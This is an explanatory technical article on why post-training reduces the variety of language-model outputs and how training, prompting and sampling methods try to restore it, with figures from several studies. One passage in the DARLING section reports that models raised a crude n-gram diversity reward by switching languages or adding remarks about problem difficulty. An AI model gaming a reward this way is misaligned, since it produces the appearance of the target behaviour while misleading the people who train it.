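Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a base model solves each in 10% of its attempts. After training, the model solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 50%, and the base model overtakes it at k = 7. By k = 32, the base model reaches 97%.

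Yue and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement-trained models did better than their base models when both had few attempts, but worse when both had many. This suggests that training made good solutions more reliable without adding many new ones.

Later work casts doubt on whether reinforcement learning is the main cause of lost variety. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), by Dang and colleagues, found that pass@k already falls during SFT while pass@1 rises, because the model converges on one line of reasoning and one final answer per problem. Reinforcement learning then fails to restore the lost diversity. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss during reinforcement learning to overtraining, in which case stopping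 earlier might prevent some of it.

The Olmo 3 results allow only a limited test of the dispute, because they report pass@k up to k = 16, which is too few attempts to test a claim about large numbers of them. On geometry problems, pass@16 was 50% for the base model, 52% to 58% for the RL-Zero models, 60% for Think and 63% for Instruct. All six RL-Zero models also beat the base model on algebra, so reinforcement learning by itself didn't narrow what the model could solve in mathematics within 16 attempts. MBPP shows a crossover. The Instruct model led the base model at the first attempt (38% to 24%) but fell just behind it at 16 (53.2% to 54.0%), a gap of four problems out of 500, while the Think model stayed ahead at 58%. The clearest loss was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where pass@16 fell from 29% to about 19% in both the Think and Instruct lines.

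Given many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. A high pass@k is better evidence of ability on tasks where guessing rarely works, such as writing a program that has to pass thorough tests. A high pass@k is also useful only to someone who can recognize the correct attempt.

A lower pass@k also doesn't show that a problem has become unsolvable. If training reduces the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, pass@100 falls from 63% to 10%, but 5,000 attempts would still almost certainly include a correct answer. The drop still matters to someone who can make only 100 attempts.

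## Why training favours typical answers, and how to train against it

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model loses variety, but not why. One explanation is that the people who judge answers prefer familiar-sounding text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Preference training would then make the model's answers more typical than those of its base version. Other possible causes are the training objective, the example answers and the chat format, and these suggest different remedies.

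### From a mild preference to a stock answer

*Verbalized Sampling* calls the raters' tendency typicality bias. It draws on findings from psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed text to be truer. It assumes that the reward for an answer y has two parts:

r(y) = merit(y) + α × log p(y)

Here p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. RLHF then looks for the trained model q that earns the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty of strength β:

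maximize Σ q(y) × [r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y))]

At the optimum, the expression in square brackets must have the same value for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise the total. Setting the brackets equal to a constant and solving for q gives

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting the two-part reward turns the bias into an exponent:

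q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit(y)/β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. This works like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α/β is 4. The exponent is then 5, and raising each probability to the fifth power gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.4. If α were 0, the probabilities would not change.

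The derivation uses the base model both as the measure of typicality and as the reference for the KL penalty. In practice the reference is usually the model after SFT, which may already have a different most likely answer. The bias would still add weight to answers that are typical under the base model, but the result would no longer be a simple power of one distribution.

### How strong is the bias?

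*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tests whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also has the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

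An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning, so it would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%. The estimate fell only to between 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

These results make some preference for typical text likely, but they don't show that all of this preference is bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or tone. The clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case α partly reflects real merit. The researchers also didn't restrict the test to open-ended prompts, such as requests for jokes, where ties in merit matter most.

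A second problem is that the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the test uses the average per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to only about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but 1.03 for the 200-token one, which is almost no sharpening. With β at 0.001, the longer answer's exponent would be about 3.9. The measured bias could therefore explain a severe collapse in one-word answers, but it could explain one in stories only if the KL penalty were very weak.

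The paper also reports how often five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred answer in four preference datasets. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't match these answers for quality, and GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of the datasets.

### The objective can narrow answers by itself

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula but leave out the bias. For any two answers, it implies

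log(q₁/q₂) = log(p₁/p₂) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

If two answers earn equal rewards, the trained model keeps the base model's odds between them, whatever the value of β. A correct solution that was a hundred times rarer than another stays a hundred times rarer. A small β magnifies even a slight difference in reward. With β at 0.001, which the researchers describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as one the base model was equally likely to give. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers the same score, so errors in the scores could determine which one the trained model produces.

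Raising β protects variety, but it also preserves the base model's bias toward common answers. In one of the paper's examples, the better of two good answers has a reward of 1.0, compared with 0.75 for the other, but is nearly seven times rarer in the base model. The optimal policy produces the better answer more often than the common one only if β is below about 0.13.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up always producing the same number, usually 1, which was already the base model's more likely output.

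The formula doesn't fully explain this experiment. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's odds, so 2 should have become no rarer relative to 1, and no run should have settled on 2. Drift during training is a likely cause. A model that happens to produce more 1s gets more reinforcement for 1s, and a weak penalty does little to correct the imbalance. If the two numbers began with equal odds and β were 0.001, never producing one of them would increase the penalty by only 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer.

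*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. Before these papers, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had called the standard reinforcement learning objective flawed for language models because it leads to "distribution collapse".

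### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a perfect reward model wouldn't solve the problem either. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, maximizing reward without a KL penalty produces the first answer every time. Adding the penalty prevents this but carries over the reference model's biases. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the trained model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer the first.

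Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. Multiplying each drink's probability under the reference model by the share of people who prefer it gives 0.9 × 0.3 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.7 for tea, so the trained model suggests coffee 79% of the time. If the reference model had suggested coffee 99% of the time, the trained model would suggest it 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's preference practically disappears, preference collapse.

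They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, since each extra token lowers an answer's probability. But these are the probabilities of specific wordings, so the odds between the underlying ideas may be less extreme. One way of recommending tea may be a million times less probable than one way of recommending coffee, even if the model recommends each drink equally often.

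The argument also assumes that a model should reproduce the spread of people's preferences. That is reasonable for a model that simulates a survey, but someone who wants ten plots for a novel may prefer that all good ideas be equally likely, regardless of how many people like each one.

### Narrow examples and fixed formats

SFT can reduce variety without any raters or rewards, because it trains the model to imitate its examples. Springer and colleagues showed this with SimpleStories, a collection of synthetic stories labeled by topic and persona. They fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 stories each, with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics, and the same was true of personas.

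Fine-tuning on the answers of one or two teacher models could have the same effect if the teachers repeat themselves. But fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model, because the effect depends on how varied the examples are compared with the model's own answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the data.

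The chat template, the fixed set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer, may also contribute. Because the same markers surround every fine-tuning example, they could become a cue for the narrow style of those examples. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that format conventions learned in post-training narrow the range of a model's answers, and *Verbalized Sampling* cites the same work for the effect of rigid templates.

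### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes could act on the same model, and the typicality account relies on the KL formula. The losses at each stage limit how much of the lost variety raters' preferences can explain. Olmo 3's Think line lost 62% of its variety during SFT, before its own preference training began, so preference labels can't have caused that loss directly. They could have caused it indirectly if preference training had already narrowed the teacher models.

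Each explanation makes a different prediction that an experiment could test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | The base model's favorite gains on equally good rivals, especially at low β | Subtract the estimated bias from the reward and retrain |
| Small reward gaps | The top-scoring answer wins, even if it was rare | Round the rewards so that near-ties become ties |
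| Drift between ties | Repeated runs settle on different answers | Train again with new random seeds |
| Preference collapse | The reference model's odds persist against the majority's preference | Change the reference model and keep the reward |
| Narrow examples | Variety follows the variety of the examples | Use more varied teachers for the same prompts |
| Chat template | Variety returns when the template is absent | Give the same model the same request without the template |

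Researchers could distinguish typicality bias from the plain KL account by plotting, for many pairs of equally good answers, the log-odds within each pair after training against the log-odds before. The plain KL account predicts a slope of 1 at any β, while typicality bias predicts a slope of 1 + α/β, which gets steeper as β falls. It is hard to establish that two answers are equally good, because raters with a typicality bias can't settle it.

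### Correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA, which gives rarer good answers a bonus. It first sets a quality threshold and picks one answer z above it as an anchor, usually the one the base model finds most probable. Every answer above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β × [log p(z) − log p(y)]

The bonus exactly offsets the base model's preference, so at the optimum all answers above the threshold are equally probable. In the three-joke example, each joke would have a probability of one third. MARA also discards the original scores of answers above the threshold, so typicality bias could affect only which answers pass the threshold.

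Many MARA runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-1.7B trained on real chat prompts. Out of ten answers, the original model gave 4.0 distinct ones, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.1 or 4.6 with two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Scores from a separate reward model also improved. But average embedding distance was no higher than after ordinary training, and was lower than the original model's.

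Xiao and colleagues instead replace most of the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, keeping the penalty only for text to which the reference model gives low probability. At the optimum, the model's odds of producing one ordinary answer rather than another match the reward model's odds of ranking it higher. In their main comparison, this reduced the mismatch between the two by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Matching preferences did not make the output more varied. In a comparison with β at 0.1, Llama-2-7B's average answer grew from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256, while entropy fell slightly, from 0.92 to between 0.82 and 0.90.

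### Choosing unusual winners

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DivPO, a method that keeps DPO's objective but changes the training pairs. Ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring of several answers to the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead groups the answers that score close to the best and those that score close to the worst. It then trains the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group to the least unusual answer in the low-scoring group. Developers can define "unusual" by low probability under the model, rare words or another model's judgment.

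The researchers tested DivPO by having Llama 3.1 8B invent people, each with a first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers then compared online DPO with online DivPO, where "online" means that new training pairs are generated as the model changes. Among 10,000 outputs from each model, distinct values made up 8.5% of the valid answers after online DPO and 54.1% after online DivPO. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points; the DivPO share is more than six times as large. Quality scores were almost the same.

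The best-performing version of DivPO had an advantage on this test because it selected training pairs by the frequency of the same names, cities and occupations that the test counted. DivPO's gains were smaller on less structured tasks. When models listed five keywords for a story, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into full paragraphs, the same setting gave 15% more distinct words and a quality score about 2% lower. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the keyword experiment required generating and scoring 100 answers for each training prompt.

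Chung and colleagues (2025) developed a related method in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) describes it as adding deviation terms to DPO's objective, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as reweighting the objective to favor unique answers. DivPO keeps only one pair per prompt, whereas reweighting can use many pairs and give more weight to those whose preferred answer is unusual. The model may then learn from answers that are unusual because they are flawed, so the method depends on reliable quality judgments.

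### Rewarding quality and difference together

DARLING rewards a model for answers that are both good and different from its other answers to the same prompt. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model write eight answers to a prompt and use a classifier to group those that express the same idea. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that belong to different groups. For example, if two of four programming jokes rely on the same pun about bugs and the other two each use a different idea, the first two keep two thirds of their quality scores and the others keep all of theirs.

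The researchers compared DARLING with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards only quality. The table shows how many of ten answers were distinct on NoveltyBench, how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, and a creative-writing rating from EQ-Bench.

| Model | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
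| with GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| with DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| with GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| with DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

DARLING's advantage comes partly from its diversity reward and partly from a second change: Li and colleagues removed the step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation. Removing that step from GRPO alone raised the 8B model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, which is more than half of the win-rate gap between GRPO and DARLING. It hardly changed GRPO's distinct score, but when the diversity reward was used, removing the step raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49.

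The distinct scores also need some caution, because the classifier in the reward was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. Part of the gain could come from learning what such a classifier counts as different. Mathematics provides a more independent check, because its scores depend on whether answers are correct. In four competitions, DARLING raised average pass@128 by 7.6 points for a 4B model and 10.2 points for a 14B model compared with GRPO, and it also raised pass@1. These gains suggest that the models tried more approaches.

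One of the paper's examples shows a possible drawback of DARLING. A user asks for a single website for buying a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but added a long justification each time despite the request. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because they give different reasons. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1% and GRPO's was 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

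A cruder reward, for unusual four-word sequences instead of different ideas, was easier to exploit. With it, the 8B model reached only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, models often raised the reward by writing in another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty.

### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues propose annotation-anchored training, which separates the choice of subject from the writing. During pretraining, another model labels each passage with short tags for features such as its topic, location and characters, and the new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage. During SFT, the example answers also have tags, but the model's errors in predicting them don't count toward the loss. The model can therefore learn how to write a good answer about a given subject without learning which subjects are common in the examples.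 When someone asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as Baghdad for the location, and then writes a story that fits them.

The headline result of six times less collapse than ordinary SFT comes from the largest model on one test, the "Once upon a time" stories. The table shows the average entropy of the story labels.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored |
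|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

At 2.5B, the model lost 1.68 with ordinary SFT and 0.26 with annotation-anchored training, about one sixth as much. At 1B, annotation-anchored training reduced the loss to a little under half that of ordinary SFT. Accuracy hardly changed. The two 2.5B models averaged 62.3% and 62.4% on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, and the annotation-anchored model scored one point higher on school mathematics.

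The main drawback is that developers have to plan for the method before pretraining. When Springer and colleagues applied it to a 1B model without annotated pretraining, entropy was 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. The model also has to generate tags before each answer, since skipping them at 2.5B reduced entropy from 8.30 to 7.01. Labeling the pretraining text takes extra computation, and in the experiments the tags replaced some of that text.

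These experiments stopped after SFT. Later preference training could still push the model toward typical tags or typical ways of writing about them, so it is unknown whether the method resists typicality bias.

### Stories that differ in the wrong ways

A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, examined two features of stories that the usual measures don't target: the emotional arc, which is the pattern of rising and falling feeling, and the type of opening, such as dialogue or description. Diversity in both collapsed even when the researchers used training methods designed to preserve it. Their preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies implicit signals in the preference data.

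A diversity reward directly encourages only the differences it measures. If it counts distinct words, a model can earn it with new names and settings while every story moves from loss to quiet acceptance. If the quality reward favours that arc, training will still push every story toward it. A reward based on a plot classifier is harder to earn with superficial changes, but it may also miss a shared emotional arc.

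Rewarding variety in emotional arcs might restore it, but the same problem could then appear in pacing, moral outlook or another feature nobody has measured. Developers who train for diversity therefore need to test it with measures not used in training, and to have people read whole sets of stories to look for similarities the measures miss.

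## Testing whether "surprising" answers are themselves stereotyped

People often try to fix a repetitive model by asking it to be original. This request changes the probabilities of the possible answers but not the sampling method, and one answer is still the most likely. The answers become more varied if this one is less dominant than the previous most likely answer, but if it is just as dominant, the model repeats a new stock answer as often as it repeated the old one.

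It is easy to miss that one stock answer has replaced another, because the new answer does differ from the old one. Novelty has risen relative to the plain answers, but diversity may have stayed the same or fallen.

In *Asking AI to be as creative as possible*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user called Daniela describes repeatedly asking ChatGPT what it would invent if it could create things just by thinking of them. The answers varied, though most were devices for clean energy or less pollution. When Daniela added "Be as creative as possible", ChatGPT always answered with the "Dream Weaver", a headset that records dreams. This is an anecdote without counts, and another user got a different invention each time, although two had similar names, the "Mood Muffin" and the "Mood Morphing Mug".

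### "Marcus" and "Amara"

Smith's early 2026 blog post *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* reports a larger informal experiment. Five Claude models of the 4.5 and 4.6 generations received about 37,500 requests in total for a random name, half for male names and half for female names. The plain version asked for a name chosen at random. The elaborate version allowed any name from any culture in history and told the model to imagine them all as a "flat, uniform distribution".

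Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" to all 100 plain requests for a male name. Across the five models together, the elaborate version of the request more than doubled the number of different names and raised the entropy by about one bit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's entropy instead fell from 3.9 to 3.1 bits, so its effective number of names dropped from about 15 to about 9. Its most common names under the plain prompt included Marcus, James and Emma. Under the elaborate one they were Amara, Hiroshi and Henrik, which Smith sees as signaling cultural breadth.

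Smith says that 48% of this model's female names under the elaborate prompt were "Amara", but the true share was probably about 96%. According to the same post, Amara and Marcus made up 37% of everything Sonnet 4.5 returned, which is possible only if the 48% is a share of male and female answers together. In the trials with no random text in the prompt, the model answered "Amara" all 333 times.

The experiment also tested whether adding random text to the prompt would increase variety. Without it, the five models gave 288 different names in total. With 16 random characters they gave 672, and with 64 characters 593. Four common English words, such as "year fire jacket suppose", worked better than any string of characters, and the best conditions produced nearly 800 names. Smith suggests that familiar words bring up associations the model can use, while a long string of noise is easy to ignore,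 but he doesn't test this explanation. Sometimes random characters produced no variety at all. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" all 111 times, even though each request contained a different string of 32 characters.

The experiment is limited as a test of originality because its prompts asked for random names rather than original ones, and required answers in JSON, a format that Parikh found makes models' answers more alike. The comparison between the two versions of the prompt is still fair because both required JSON, but the same models might repeat themselves less in an ordinary chat.

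### Rewording a request for metaphors

Schaeffer and colleagues, who had criticized the similarity baseline of the Artificial Hivemind study, tested rewording more systematically. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives chosen in advance. One alternative added the word "creative", another asked for something original and memorable without clichés, and a third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else. Each model answered each version 50 times per topic.

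All five alternatives increased the embedding measures of diversity, both within each model and for all models pooled. The poet prompt had the largest effect. Claude Fable 5 then sorted samples of the answers by idea for the plain request, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the usual choice. The table compares the plain request with the poet prompt.

| Measure, all models pooled | Plain request | Poet prompt |
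|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (roughly, how many independent directions the embeddings vary in) | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Most common idea, as a share of classified answers | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The prompt to avoid the usual choice gave similar results on ideas, with a share of 0.35 for the most common idea and an effective number of 3.97. The most common idea's share fell, but the rise in the number of ideas was too small and inconsistent to be statistically significant. Effective rank nearly tripled at the same time, so it shouldn't be treated as a count of ideas.

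The labels may also have missed some new ideas, because an idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 sampled answers for a topic expressed it. The share of answers that fitted no such idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these answers may have been vague, but others may have contained good metaphors that appeared in no other answer. If every unclassified answer had expressed a separate idea, the effective number of ideas would have risen from about 8 to at least 20. With only 12 topics, the significance test could also have missed a moderate improvement.

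Rewording the request did not clearly make the models' answers more different from one another. The embedding distance between the models' average answers fell by 3% to 12% under four of the alternative wordings and rose by 4% under the fifth. The researchers did not measure whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors.

### Newer ideas that still resemble one another

Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to familiar ideas when solving a problem "fixation". In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested ways of overcoming it in five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used 81 design briefs, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online, and 25 prompts. Two prompts were plain requests for ideas, most of the others followed established creativity methods, and four were written specifically for language models.

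They defined an idea's novelty as its embedding distance from the nearest idea from the plain prompts. Novelty averaged about 0.47 for the plain prompts and 0.53 for the best of the four special prompts. Only one version of TRIZ, an engineering method, scored higher, at 0.54. The researchers think that explicit instructions to "think outside the box", or words such as "wild", mattered more than the steps of a creativity method. The special prompts also made the ideas within each list slightly more varied.

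In another part of the experiment, when the researchers added a surprising adjective to a brief, the ideas moved further from the usual ones but became more alike within each list. Part of the gain in novelty is expected, because the adjective changes the task.

Carichon and colleagues also report that ideas from different models stayed similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology. This fits a shared stereotype of innovation, but the evidence is limited because all the measures of novelty and diversity came from embeddings, and the study had no human answers to the same briefs for comparison.

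### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

A model's stock answer can be rare in human writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, using five plain prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times more frequent in these stories than in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

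The lighthouse keeper would therefore look original compared with published fiction. The training data don't explain the pattern in any simple way either. Fewer than 4% of the stories in the post-training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models, contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but they haven't tested this.

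Similar repetition appears in jokes and plots. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) identified 25 jokes that kept recurring when researchers asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 often repeated combinations of quite idiosyncratic plot elements, both across their own stories and across each other's. The models rarely reproduced plot elements from the human-written originals. These studies, like Hamilton and Mimno's, used ordinary requests. They show that unusual-looking answers can be stereotyped, but they did not test how asking for originality would change the answers.

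The divergent association test, which asks for unrelated words, comes closer. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave it to six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, so each would appear, on average, in about one in four ten-word lists. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families. Schapiro and colleagues don't report how often people choose the same words.

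### Telling a model what to avoid

Another approach is to tell the model which answers are too common. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested this on 20 models and model variants, using stories in four languages. Its main measure is the probability that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories have the same name, which averaged 7.3% under ordinary requests.

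An instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. The probability rose by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance, and it rose in 13 of the 20 models. Names were repeated at least as often by variants that reasoned before writing as by those that didn't.

Banning each model's 20 most common names worked better, but other names partly replaced them. "Hemlock" appeared 44 times in one Gemma model's stories, and "Fitzwilliam" appeared 51 times in stories by a version of that model trained to avoid stock phrases. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, called 78 of them "Zorvath". Many of the new names were invented. In English stories, the share of names found in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

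Banning names cut the probability of a match from 7.3% to about 1.6%, so the researchers' conclusion that a ban only displaces the repetition is too strong. They reduced the probability further, to 0.4%, by having the model propose several sets of names for each story and rejecting sets that contained names it had already used too often. Unlike a fixed list of banned names, this method can catch new names as the model starts to overuse them.

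### People asked to imagine something new

People have a related difficulty, since their inventions can be new in detail but still share a familiar plan. *Incongruent Objects Are Surprising But Do Not Inspire More Original Ideas* (Ross, Agnoli and Glăveanu, 2025) describes a 1994 study in which Thomas Ward asked people to invent aliens. The aliens stayed close to the human form, with symmetrical bodies, sense organs and limbs.

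Surprising people doesn't reliably make their ideas more original. In four experiments with 964 participants, Ross and colleagues showed people pictures of objects in ordinary or incongruous settings, such as a bicycle helmet floating in a kitchen, and asked for new uses for the objects. The incongruous pictures surprised people more but didn't lead to more original uses.

The parallel with language models is loose, because two aliens with limbs and eyes can still be very different, while 333 answers of "Amara" are identical. Even so, it means a fair test of whether models' surprising answers are unusually stereotyped would need to compare them with people's answers to the same request for originality.

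### The paired-request test

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in the rewording experiment included Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Parikh's one-word tests show that some later models still repeat themselves under plain requests, but they don't show what happens when someone asks those models for originality. One generation can make a large difference. In Smith's experiment, the effective number of names was about 22 for Sonnet 4.5 and about 79 for each of the two 4.6 models. Anyone relying on a newer model should therefore test it directly:

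1. Write a plain request and an "original" version that differs only in the added instruction. Keep the format, length limit and sampling settings the same.
2. Collect at least 50 answers to each version from each of several models, preferably by different developers. Start a new conversation for every answer.
3. Mix all the answers, hide where they came from, and label the main idea of each. Use one set of labels throughout, and give an idea its own label even if it occurs only once.
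4. For each model and version, record the most common idea, its modal share and the effective number of ideas.
5. For each pair of models, calculate the probability that one answer from each expresses the same idea. To do this, multiply the two models' shares for every idea and add up the products.
6. Repeat the test with other subjects and other ways of asking for originality.

Suppose two models have to choose a pet for a fictional detective, and each answers each version 100 times.

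| | Plain request | "Original" request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | cat 50, dog 30, parrot 20 | octopus 70, raven 20, tortoise 10 |
| Model B | dog 60, cat 30, parrot 10 | octopus 60, axolotl 30, raven 10 |
| Modal share, A and B | 50% and 60% | 70% and 60% |
| Effective number, A and B | 2.8 and 2.5 | 2.2 and 2.5 |
| Probability that A and B match | 35% | 44% |

When asked for an "original" pet, model A gives less varied answers than before, model B's answers are no more varied, and the two models agree more often. Measuring novelty only by whether the pets are absent from the plain answers would miss this, because all of them are. Counting matches on old favorites separately from matches on new ones, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues do for names, shows that matches on the old pets fall from 35% to zero, while matches on new pets rise from zero to 44%.

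Small differences between modal shares may be due to chance. When the shares are near 50%, a difference is inconclusive if it is under about 20 percentage points with 50 answers per version, or under about 14 points with 100.

If the modal share falls and the effective number rises, the instruction has increased variety, and the next step is to check that the answers are still good. If each model has a different dominant surprising answer, asking several models will produce more variety than asking one repeatedly. This was partly true of the names, since Haiku 4.5 often gave "Sophie" and Opus 4.6 often gave "Lorraine". Switching between models won't help much if the octopus is the most common answer for all of them.

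## Getting more varied answers by prompting and sampling

Asking a model to be original often replaces one stock answer with another, but some other prompts and sampling methods work better. The right choice depends on whether one person wants many different answers or many people each want one. A comedian who wants twenty coffee jokes can stay in one conversation and keep asking for a different one. This doesn't help when a thousand people each ask a chatbot for one joke, because each starts a new conversation and may get the same first joke.

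### Raising the temperature

Temperature is easy to change, and many services set it below 1 by default. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) measured its effect on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose recommended temperature is 0.6. They sampled eight answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 handwritten prompts. Even the baseline prompt asked for a diverse answer.

| Method | Distinct answers in eight | Utility |
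|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 (baseline) | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 5.03 | 5.52 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random string as a seed | 6.19 | 5.92 |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added almost one distinct answer and gave the highest utility in the table. But a higher temperature does little when a model strongly favors one answer, and much higher settings produce nonsense, as janus found at 1.9. Users can't change the temperature on some reasoning models.

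### The min-p dispute

Top-p and min-p discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.09 when the top token has a probability of 0.9 and 0.02 when it has a probability of 0.2. Min-p never improves a rare token's odds relative to the top token. Its supposed benefit is that removing nonsensical tokens lets users raise the temperature further.

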